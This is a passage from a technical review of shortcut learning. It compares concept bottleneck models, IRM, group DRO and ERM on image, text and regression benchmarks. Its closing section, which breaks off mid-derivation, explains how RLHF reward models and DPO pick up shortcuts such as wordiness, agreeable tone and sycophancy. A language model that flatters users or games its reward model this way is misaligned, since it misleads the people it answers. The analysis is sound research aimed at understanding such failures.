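In the linear example, S copies C in training. If U is independent of C, the bottleneck predicts C and the residual is U. S doesn't help predict this residual, so f_x puts weight only on U, and the full model is C + U, which is the true rule.

CCM RES fails when U and S are correlated. In that case the bottleneck predicts (1 + r)·C and the residual is U − r·C. Since S = C in training, f_x can subtract r·C by using C, S or any mixture of the two. The minimum-norm solution takes half from each, which gives

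Ŷ = (1 + r/2)·C + U − (r/2)·S

At r = 0.5 the shortcut still gets a weight of −0.25, half the size of its weight in the standard minimum-norm solution.

The other version, CCM EYE, uses a penalty called "expert yielded estimates". The model is a weighted sum of the known concepts and the features in the last layer of a standard model, with weights θ_c and θ_x. Training minimises the empirical risk plus λ times

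J = ‖θ_x‖₁ + √(‖θ_x‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²)

where ‖θ_x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights on the standard model's features and ‖θ_c‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights on the concepts. Weights on the standard model's features enter the penalty twice, so they cost more than weights on the concepts.

In the linear example, every solution with zero loss has weight 1 − t on C, t on S and 1 on U. The penalties compare as follows:

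| Shortcut's share t | Sum of squares (L2) | Sum of absolute values (L1) | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.08 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Of the three penalties, only EYE singles out t = 0, where the model ignores the shortcut. U keeps its weight as long as λ is small. Wang and colleagues choose the largest λ at which accuracy on held-out data is not significantly worse than a standard model's. All of this holds whatever the correlation between C and U, which is EYE's advantage over CCM RES.

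The result requires features on a common scale. If S is B times as large as C, the minimum stays at t = 0 only when B is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4. At B = 3 the shortcut's share is 0.2, still far below the 0.9 under L2.

EYE also requires the shortcut to be redundant given the known concepts. Suppose the label is C + U₁ + U₂, where C is known, U₁ and U₂ are unknown, and all three are independent with variance 1. Suppose also that the shortcut S equals U₁ + U₂ in training. After rescaling S to variance 1, the penalty is 3.15 if the model uses S and 4.24 if it uses the two unknown concepts, so EYE selects the shortcut. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* reports simulations in which EYE even increased reliance on such a shortcut. In a small neural network, penalties on the first layer failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts,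 probably because later layers can amplify small weights. CCM EYE avoids that problem by penalising only the last layer.

### Birds with noisy photographs

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on the bird photographs, with image noise as the shortcut. They added more noise to the pictures of some species than to others, as might happen with birds that are hard to photograph in the wild. To satisfy redundancy, they made the noise level depend on the species only through the known concepts, such as beak colour. The biased test set had the same link between noise and species as the training data, and the clean test set had no added noise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

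| Model | Biased test data | Clean test data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.7 | 55.8 |
| Concept bottleneck | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| Standard model also given C | 76.0 | 69.7 |
| CCM RES | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| CCM EYE | 76.0 | 75.2 |

The standard model's accuracy fell 20 points on data without the noise. The bottleneck model's accuracy did not fall, but on the biased data it was about four points below the others'. Both concept credible models matched the standard model on the biased data and kept that accuracy on the clean data.

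CCM EYE and the standard model that also received C differ only in the penalty, which the standard model sets to zero. Without the penalty, accuracy on the clean data fell by 6.3 points. Supplying concepts as extra inputs is therefore not enough, because nothing in ERM favours them over the shortcut.

The concept predictor also had an advantage unrelated to its labels, because Wang and colleagues trained it on images without the shortcut, in which the noise did not depend on the species. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the value of concept labels from the value of unbiased training images. When they trained the concept predictor on increasingly biased images, both concept credible models still outperformed the other methods except at the maximum bias.

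They also broke the redundancy assumption by replacing some of the known concepts with random numbers. The noise level still depended on the original concepts, so it now carried information that C lacked. The bottleneck did much worse as a result. The concept credible models beat the other methods as long as any real concept remained, and did about as well as the standard model when none did.

### Patient sex in chest X-rays

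The other main experiment used chest X-rays to detect edema, an excess of fluid in the lungs. Wang and colleagues had no concept labels for this task, so they trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart, a related condition, and used the 2,048 features of its last layer as C. The shortcut was the patient's sex. They removed some women with edema and some men without it from the training data until the correlation between male sex and edema was 0.65. They then tested on sets where this correlation ranged from 1 to −1.

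Every method got worse as the correlation reversed. CCM EYE did better than the alternatives across the range, but it still relied on sex. Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy failing, since sex helped predict edema in the training data even given C. Invariance is doubtful too, because nobody has checked whether the 2,048 unnamed features encode the patient's sex.

The rule for choosing λ makes it hard to avoid some reliance on such a shortcut. It rules out any penalty that clearly lowers accuracy on validation data that has the same bias as the training data, and ignoring an informative shortcut lowers that accuracy. A model trained this way on Colored MNIST would still use colour for the same reason. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that experts examine whatever the model has learned beyond C.

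### Concept leakage

The invariance assumption is about C, but in practice a model has only predictions of C. A bone-spur detector is itself a standard model, trained to predict bone spurs. If spurs are more common on films from the mobile scanner, the detector can learn through ERM to use the scanner's traces. Koh and colleagues caution that concept accuracy would still be high on a validation set with the same skew.

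Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, found signs of this in a model that represents each bird concept as a vector. The vectors for the original photographs often differed substantially from those for versions with different backgrounds, although the birds were the same.

Predicted concepts can also contain information about the label that the true concepts lack, which researchers call leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The dataset contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concepts were useless and accuracy should have been 50%. A classifier given the predicted probabilities of the two concepts reached 69%, even though the concept predictor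 had trained without the parity labels. The probabilities vary with how far an image lies from the boundary for "4" or "5", so they also reflect other aspects of its shape.

Joint training makes leakage worse when a concept is missing. In one experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concept labels for only two of them. If those two have the same sign, they determine the label; otherwise it is equally likely to be positive or negative. The best possible AUC from the two true concepts alone is 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its two concept outputs also carried information about the third number.

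*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that leakage is impossible if the concept predictor is trained separately and its outputs are rounded to 0 or 1. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious because even a moderate number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image in some detail. Ten such concepts can distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of image.

A model with high concept accuracy can still have leakage, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, so researchers test for leakage directly. In one test, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains the model with the concept labels shuffled among the images. A model that predicts through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. The same paper found strong leakage in a model that uses no human concept labels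 and passes continuous concept scores to its last layer.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not necessarily a fault, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and an accurate model needs some other source of information. With only 22 bird concepts, an independent bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled features reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well. An extra training loss, computed with the true concepts in place of the predicted ones, kept the second model responsive to corrections by a user.

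Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Correcting a concept must affect the part of the representation that encodes it, and the remaining part, R, must satisfy

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here I(Y; R | C) measures how much R reduces the uncertainty about the label once C is known. R must therefore retain everything in the input that helps predict the label beyond C. That includes U and any shortcut that violates redundancy. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a general problem of neural networks. The argument justifies an additional channel but leaves open how to keep S out of it.

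### Right labels from wrong concepts

Concept labels are expensive to collect, so some models learn the concepts from the final label and a known rule. In one such neuro-symbolic model, a network reads two handwritten digits and a fixed rule adds them. The training data give only the sum, so the network must learn to recognise the digits without digit labels.

This creates another ambiguity. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, give the example of two images with the sum 10. Nine digit pairs fit, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). The probability that the model assigns to the label is the total over all nine:

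P(sum = 10 | images) = P(1, 9 | images) + … + P(9, 1 | images)

Moving probability from one pair to another leaves the total unchanged, so the loss is the same for a network that reads the digits correctly and one that answers (8, 2) every time. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls a solution a *reasoning shortcut* if it fits the training labels as well as possible but uses the wrong concepts. More examples of the same kind don't help, because the wrong concepts fit those too.

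Other combinations of digits can resolve the ambiguity. If the training data include a pair of 5s labelled with the sum 10, and the same network reads both images, it has to read each as a 5. When the data include every combination, addition has no reasoning shortcuts. MNIST-EvenOdd, a standard test, does have shortcuts because its training pairs cover only some combinations and never mix an odd digit with an even one.

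Some rules leave the concepts ambiguous even when the training data contains every combination of them. Suppose each example is a pair of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is the exclusive-or of the two digits. A model that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every label right. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) reports that 11 of 20 training runs learned this swapped version.

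A wrong concept matters once someone reuses it for another task. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still always stops correctly. But if an autonomous ambulance uses the same concepts with a rule that lets it ignore red lights in emergencies, it will also ignore pedestrians.

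The ambiguity grows when the model has to learn the rule as well as the concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) defines a *joint reasoning shortcut* as a combination of concepts and rule that fits the training labels perfectly but differs from the intended one by more than a relabelling of the concepts. When the label is whether the sum of two small digits is odd, the paper counts 64 reasoning shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 joint ones if the model must learn it.

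In one example, a model is given two digits and must output 1 if exactly one of them is odd, and 0 otherwise. The training data includes (even, even), (odd, odd) and (odd, even) pairs, but no (even, odd) pairs. A model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer on every training pair, but gives −1 instead of 1 on (even, odd).

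Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck on such data with different kinds of supervision. "Rule labels" are examples that give both the true digits and the final label. Scores are F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

| Extra supervision | Pairs like those in training | Unseen (even, odd) pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule labels | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
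| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Even a full set of concept labels was not enough alone, because the labels ensure that the network reads the digits correctly but do not determine the rule for combinations that never appear in training. With both kinds of supervision, the predictions were accurate, but the learned rule scored only 0.69 when given the true digits of the unseen pairs. Correct medical concepts can also leave the rule undetermined. If bone spurs and joint-space narrowing always occur together in training, the last layer can use either in place of the other.

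### What a few concept labels can fix

When the rule is known, very few concept labels may be enough to fix the meaning of the concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, labelled a single image of each digit in MNIST-EvenOdd. For one type of neuro-symbolic model, this raised the accuracy of the predicted digits from 13% to 95%.

In the version by Galván-López and colleagues, the network converts the labelled images of each digit, along with slightly altered copies, into vectors and averages them into a prototype for that digit. It assigns a new image a high probability for a digit if the image's vector lies close to that digit's prototype. If two images have the sum 10, nine pairs of digits fit the label equally well, and training favours the pairs whose prototypes lie close to the images' vectors.

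The prototype-based method read 96% of digits correctly on MNIST-EvenOdd, against 27% for an earlier method that searched the possible pairs without labelled images. Keeping more candidate pairs did not improve the earlier method, so its errors came from a lack of information about the digits and not just from too little searching. On a second task, judging whether small Sudoku boards were valid, removing the prototypes lowered the F1 score from 88.5% to 32.0%.

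A second task that uses the same concepts can also narrow the choice. Of the nine pairs that sum to 10, only (2, 8) and (8, 2) have a product of 16. But *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) cautions that neither concept labels nor additional tasks remove every joint reasoning shortcut.

Handwritten digits are a favourable case because most 7s look alike. Bone spurs vary in size and position, so one labelled example would probably represent them less well. If the only labelled film with a spur came from the mobile scanner, the spur prototype could also encode that scanner's grain. Labelling several films from different scanners would reduce that risk. But nobody can label even one film for an unknown concept.

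## How standard training compares with methods given groups or environments

Plain ERM uses neither group labels nor environment labels. A group label records the value of the shortcut for each training example, such as the type of scanner, while an environment label records only the example's source, such as the hospital. Assigning either label doesn't require anyone to name a concept.

### What each method is told

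Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training data into groups by label and shortcut, and minimises the highest of the groups' average losses:

minimise over f: max over groups g of R_g(f)

Group DRO gives each group a weight during training and raises it while that group's loss is high. In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, the colour rule has an average error of 15%, but its error is 100% in the groups where colour and label disagree. The shape rule has an error of 25% in every group. ERM therefore selects the colour rule, while group DRO selects the shape rule. Combining the two features cannot bring the worst group's error below 25%, because any change that lowers the error in one group raises it three times as much in another.

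Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs only the environment of each example. It looks for a representation Φ on which a single last layer w is optimal in every training environment e at once:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise R_e(w∘Φ) for each e separately

Suppose Φ contains only colour, coded ±1. The best weight for colour is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first environment of Colored MNIST and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no single last layer is optimal in both. If Φ contains only shape, the best weight is 1.10 in both environments.

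This nested problem is too hard to solve directly. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, describe the usual approximation, in which the network outputs the score itself and a dummy multiplier w stays fixed at 1:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·(slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The slope is zero when scaling the scores up or down would not reduce that environment's loss. A colour model fitted to the pooled data has a weight of 1.73. It is overconfident in the first environment, with a slope of +0.087, and underconfident in the second, with a slope of −0.087. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, so they give ERM no signal, but IRM squares them before adding. The squares add up to only 0.015, while the colour model's summed loss is 0.28 lower than the shape model's, so the multiplier λ must exceed about 19 for the shape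 model to have the lower total.

IRM is less effective in large networks because they can memorise their training examples. Under the logistic loss, the slope that IRM penalises is the average of (p − y) times the score, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label. Once a network has memorised its training examples, the errors p − y are close to zero in every environment, so the penalty is close to zero whichever features the network uses. Group DRO has a similar problem, since every group's training loss is then close to zero.

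A third approach splits the representation into a task part z₁ and a shortcut part z₂. In Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, one last layer predicts the diagnosis from z₁, another predicts the shortcut from z₂, and training minimises

½·(loss on the diagnosis + loss on the shortcut) + λ·D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how dependent the two parts are. This requires a shortcut label for every training image. It also contains a conflict. If diagnosis and shortcut match in 95% of balanced training data, two parts that encode them perfectly have a correlation of 0.9, so the penalty discourages correct answers. Rebalancing, which samples the rare combinations more often, removes the conflict.

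Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, add that splitting a representation into a shortcut part and a task part may only weaken the shortcut signal in the task part, without removing it. They found that Chroma-VAE, an earlier splitting method, was robust with a classifier that compares distances between representations, but mostly lost this advantage with logistic regression, which can amplify the remaining signal. Their method keeps the whole representation and adds noise to the features most correlated with the label. It needs no shortcut labels, but it assumes that the shortcut predicts the label better than the task features do, which inputs and labels alone cannot confirm.

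### DomainBed and the case for ERM

In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a test suite of seven existing image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and a model trains on some of them and is tested on another. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned every method equally carefully, ERM did about as well as the methods built for distribution shift. IRM and similar methods also had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a 2021 collection of shifts from real applications.

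There are good reasons to expect this. ERM uses every feature that predicts the label, and many of them still work in a new domain. A method that enforces invariance can discard useful features along with the shortcut. Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini also note this drawback in *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026). ERM's representation is also often good enough that it needs only a new last layer fitted to balanced data.

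Some later methods improved on ERM's DomainBed scores. Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini name SWAD and MIRO as two leading ones. SWAD looks for solutions whose loss barely changes when the weights change slightly, and MIRO adds a penalty based on mutual information. Neither requires anyone to identify a shortcut, so their success is only weak evidence about whether removing shortcuts helps.

### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts

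ERM's good results are evidence against shortcut removal only if models that use shortcuts score worse on the tests. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that, apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed datasets were not designed to test spurious correlations. Changing from photographs to sketches makes the task harder but doesn't necessarily reverse a correlation the model learned.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, turned this objection into a test. On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy on the shifted data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". The researchers derived conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on a shortcut, and showed that strong accuracy on the line should not appear when those conditions hold.

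A variation on Colored MNIST shows why. Models that follow colour a share q of the time and shape otherwise have a training accuracy of 75% + 10q points. If colour agrees with the label in 10% of test images, their test accuracy is 75% − 65q points, so the models with the highest training accuracy have the lowest test accuracy. If agreement falls only from 85% in training to 80% in the test, test accuracy is 75% + 5q points. Colour is still an unstable feature, but the model that uses it most is the most accurate, and a method that removes it loses accuracy.

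According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an audit of image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS found that many of them show "accuracy on the line", meaning that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted one. The article contrasts these datasets with a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

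Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the same kind of benchmark for subsets of the shifted data on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution do worse. They found such subsets, sometimes covering more than half of the shifted test set. This is evidence against a possible defence of ERM, that these benchmarks reflect real shifts and harmful shortcuts are simply rare. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives an example from this work, in which chest X-ray models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

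This kind of search would also pick up mislabelled images, on which better models score lower because their correct predictions are marked wrong. The subsets are more convincing when their members have something in common, as these patients do. But a negative trend does not show which feature caused the models' errors.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best method varies across benchmarks with known shortcuts, and judged some of these benchmarks invalid for comparing methods. An average over many benchmarks can therefore hide how a method performs on the one that resembles the intended use.

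### Test-like images in pretraining

Results from large pretrained models seem to support standard training too. CLIP, for example, recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than earlier networks trained on ImageNet. This could mean that a model trained on enough varied data learns features that carry over to new domains, or that CLIP's training data already included sketches and paintings.

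*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) supported the first explanation. CLIP lost little accuracy when it was trained without the images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's training images did.

However, removing near-copies of the test sketches leaves other sketches in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) built a classifier to separate natural photographs from "renditions" such as drawings and paintings, and applied it to about 200 million images from LAION. At least 7.9% of the images (about 16 million) were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned collection from the 2023 study. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs only, it did noticeably worse on renditions. They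 conclude that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new domains comes from having trained on them.

The choice of starting weights can distort DomainBed-style comparisons in the same way. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) found that weights pretrained on ImageNet leak information about test domains that resemble ImageNet, but not about those that differ greatly from it.

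*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) confirmed that training on more varied domains helps CLIP with unseen ones, but adding a domain to the training data did not always help with classes missing from that domain. This matters for shortcuts because a minority group is also a combination, in this case of a class and a shortcut feature. For example, a model may have seen many severe knees and many films from the fixed scanner, but few severe knees on that scanner.

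### Splitting the representation in medical images

Müller and Berens compared splitting methods on three tasks in which the label and a shortcut matched in 95% of the training images. The tasks were to tell low digits from high ones, with stroke thickness as the shortcut; to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut; and to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, with an artificial filter as the shortcut. They tested the methods on images in which the correlation was reversed.

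They tried three measures of dependence between the two parts of the representation. Distance correlation compares the distances between examples in one part with those in the other. MINE trains an extra network to estimate the mutual information between the parts. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares their distributions. They also tested an adversarial method, which trains the representation so that a second classifier cannot recover the shortcut. The table gives the AUC on the reversed test sets, times 100. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the task representation (chance is 50%).

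| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Sex readable from chest X-ray task part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88 | 46 | 74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 | 54% |
| MINE | 98 | 85 | 97 | 52% |
| MMD | 91 | 49 | 82 | 82% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 | 77 | 93 | 60% |

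Rebalancing alone achieved most of the improvement. This is still ERM on resampled data, so on the chest X-rays the group labels mattered much more than the splitting. The best splitting methods had a one-point advantage there, which is well within the variation between runs. On the retinal scans, however, adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the AUC by eight points and made the results much more consistent.

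Distance correlation worked poorly on the chest X-rays without rebalancing, as expected from the conflict in its objective. MINE did well without rebalancing, so the conflict does not always prevent success, though MINE also required more training. MMD has a more basic flaw as a measure of dependence, because it is zero whenever z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, even if z₂ is an exact copy of z₁.

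The ERM baseline differed from a standard model because it also learned to predict the shortcut and its representation had only four numbers, two for each task. A larger network trained only on the diagnosis might do better or worse.

### Shortcuts in regression

When the target is a number, such as a person's age, there are no natural groups. In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied four such tasks: predicting age from a face (with ethnicity as the shortcut), temperature from a photograph of the sky (the camera), a poverty index from a satellite image (the country), and a program's running time (the programming language).

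L-MDS gives more weight to rare combinations of target and shortcut. It measures how rare a combination is by counting its examples along with those that have nearby targets or come from groups with similar target distributions. For example, a face aged 70 counts as less rare if the same group contains many faces aged 69. The other methods in the table are group DRO and DANN, an adversarial method meant to remove the shortcut from the representation. The figures are mean absolute errors, so lower is better.

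| Task | ERM | Group DRO | DANN | L-MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, in years | 7.39 | 7.43 | 7.97 | 7.30 |
| Temperature | 3.68 | 3.62 | 4.04 | 3.54 |
| Poverty index | 0.504 | 0.492 | 0.689 | 0.486 |
| Running time, in milliseconds | 268.7 | not tested | 276.0 | 243.4 |

ERM does well in this comparison. Group DRO was slightly worse than ERM on one task and slightly better on two, and DANN was worse on all four. DANN probably did poorly because removing all trace of the country or camera also removes information about the target. L-MDS beat ERM by about 1% on age and 9% on running time.

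The averages do not show the large gap between common and rare cases. ERM's error in predicting age was 4.3 years for combinations of age and ethnicity with more than 100 training examples, and 9.8 years for those with none. L-MDS had almost the same error on these unseen combinations, so better weighting did not make up for the missing data.

### IRM on text

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM under more favourable conditions. They froze a pretrained language model, DistilBERT, and trained only a linear last layer on its 768 features. ERM and IRM therefore adjusted the same set of weights on the same features, and the small last layer had little capacity to memorise.

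The experiments used book reviews, news articles and film plots, with shortcuts created as effects of the label, through confounding and through selection. The shortcut produced by the label was an inserted word associated with a class. It matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test set.

IRM beat ERM on the reversed test set in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On the training distribution, IRM did worse than ERM in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. For book reviews with inserted words, ERM scored 81.4% on the training distribution and 11.7% on the reversed test set, while IRM scored 75.8% and 67.2%.

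Another experiment used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the correlation was reversed in the test data. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. IRM's advantage was larger for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, where the text offers fewer other clues.

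The results were less clear when the shortcut was a film actor's name in a review. A moderate penalty left accuracy on the mixed test set nearly unchanged, at 74.5% against ERM's 73.9%. A penalty ten times as strong raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% when the name was misleading, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on unmodified reviews.

These experiments show that IRM can work when someone has built environments that expose the shortcut, but they provide less support for using existing environments. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier study by Dranker, He and Belinkov, in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but helped more when the researchers made the environments differ in a known bias.

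### How much environments must differ

The theory of Zhou and colleagues, in which the strength γ of the variation between environments determines how much data is needed, explains why environment design matters so much. In their linear model, with k core directions among d features and |E| environments, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k·(d − k) / (|E|·γ²)

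Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 therefore reduces the data needed by as much as having 36 times as many environments would. When Zhou and colleagues made this change in a simulation, the share of core features that a fast method found rose from 20% to 100%. Four of the twenty features were core, so picking at random would also find 20%.

A large γ is not enough if the environments differ in only a few respects. For example, comparing two hospitals with very different scanners may expose the scanner shortcut but miss one based on how both hospitals position painful knees. In general, the theorem requires at least one more environment than there are shortcut directions, so 16 directions would require 17 environments. Fewer can be enough when the shortcuts have a simpler structure.

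Even when the data identify the core features, finding them can take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct a hard case by hiding one core direction among many features that are stable but useless for prediction. They add a shortcut equal to μ_e·Y plus noise, with a different strength μ_e in each environment. An exhaustive search can find the core direction by scoring every candidate on how well it predicts the label, minus a penalty for instability, because the core direction scores highest. A fast algorithm that found it would contradict the proof's assumption about sparse search.

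Exhaustive search becomes impossible as the number of features grows. Choosing 4 features from 20 gives 4,845 combinations, but choosing 20 from 200 gives about 10²⁷. Fast methods can succeed if, for example, each shortcut's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments while each core feature's stays the same.

The hard part in this construction is finding the core direction, which would be just as well hidden if there were no shortcut. The shortcut itself is easy to detect because its correlation with the label changes, so the result is narrower than "removing shortcuts is hard". The proof also relies on a strong assumption, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it follows from better-known hardness assumptions.

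Their Colored MNIST experiment shows how the amount of data affects the comparison in practice. The oracle receives grey images, so it cannot use colour. The "colour suppression" model receives colour images but is trained to ignore colour. The figures are percentage accuracies on shifted test data.

| Training examples | Oracle | Colour suppression | IRM | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 69.0 |
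| 2,000 | 93.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 90.0 |

ERM trails the oracle by 13 points at 500 examples and by 3 points at 2,000. IRM narrows these gaps by only 3 points and 1 point respectively, so adding data helped far more than changing the method. Part of the oracle's lead may come from its simpler input.

The result does not hold for the original Colored MNIST, where label noise limits the shape rule to 75% accuracy. The labels in this version must be cleaner, and when shape nearly determines the label, more data can bring ERM close to the oracle.

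### When plain ERM is good enough

ERM is the natural choice when the training correlations will hold in deployment, or will weaken so little that the shortcut still helps. When those correlations may break, ERM can still do well if the core features nearly determine the label and the training data contain enough examples where the shortcut fails.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) gives theoretical support for this. For linear models on tasks where the core feature is easy to learn, it traces ERM's failures to two kinds of skew in the training data. Geometric skew affects the maximum-margin solution, and statistical skew slows gradient descent. Without these skews, ERM does not fail on the tasks studied.

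Experiments suggest that a spurious correlation has to be strong before it harms ERM. On the digit task of Müller and Berens, no method improved substantially on ERM until stroke thickness matched the label in more than 85% of training images. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that specialised methods beat ERM by a significant margin only when the spurious correlation was extreme, and even then they fell well short of a model trained without the shortcut. The threshold will differ between tasks because it depends on how hard the core feature is to learn.

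Better data can also make the choice of method less important. When Zhou and colleagues removed the shared bias from the training environments for Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, and group DRO's lead over it shrank from 11 points to 3. ERM ignores environments, so its improvement must come from the weaker correlation in the pooled data, although they present the result as a benefit of more diverse environments.

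Group DRO and IRM can't be used if nobody has recorded the shortcut or the environments. ERM may then be the only practical option, but it may still rely on the shortcut. For the knee X-rays, the hospital would need to check accuracy separately for all four combinations of severity and scanner. If ERM does well on all four, the hospital has no reason to replace it on account of the scanner.

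## The same problem in reward models and preference training

The same problem arises when developers train language models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns from their choices to score answers. Developers then train the language model, or *policy*, to write answers that score highly. The core feature is the quality of the answer. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* lists wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) as shortcuts that correlate with people's choices. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) adds formatting.

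### Classifying pairs of answers

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the usual design. A trained language model turns the prompt and answer into a representation h, and a linear last layer turns h into a score r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

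P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training minimises the average of −ln P over the annotators' choices, so the whole procedure is ERM. Since r is a weighted sum of the features in h, r_A − r_B is the same weighted sum of the differences between the two answers' features. The last layer is therefore a logistic regression on feature differences, and the earlier gradient formula still holds if the difference in a feature replaces its value.

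Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the same logistic loss without a separate reward model. Its score for an answer is β·ln(π(answer)/π_ref(answer)), where π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π_ref is the probability under the model before DPO training, and β controls how closely the policy stays to that earlier model. Moya and colleagues study *log-linear* policies, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of fixed features. For these policies, DPO is also a logistic regression on feature differences, and a linear reward model is the special case with β = 1 and starting weights of zero.

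### Two sources of shortcut weight

Take one core feature, quality, and one shortcut, length. For each pair, subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's, and scale both features so that the average squared difference is 1. Let μ_c and μ_s be the average differences in quality and length, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. If the scores stay close together, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line, and setting the average gradient to zero gives

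w_c + ρ·w_s = (2/β)·μ_c  and  ρ·w_c + w_s = (2/β)·μ_s

where w_c and w_s are the changes in the two weights from their starting values. Solving for the weight on length gives

w_s = (2/β)·(μ_s − ρ·μ_c)/(1 − ρ²)

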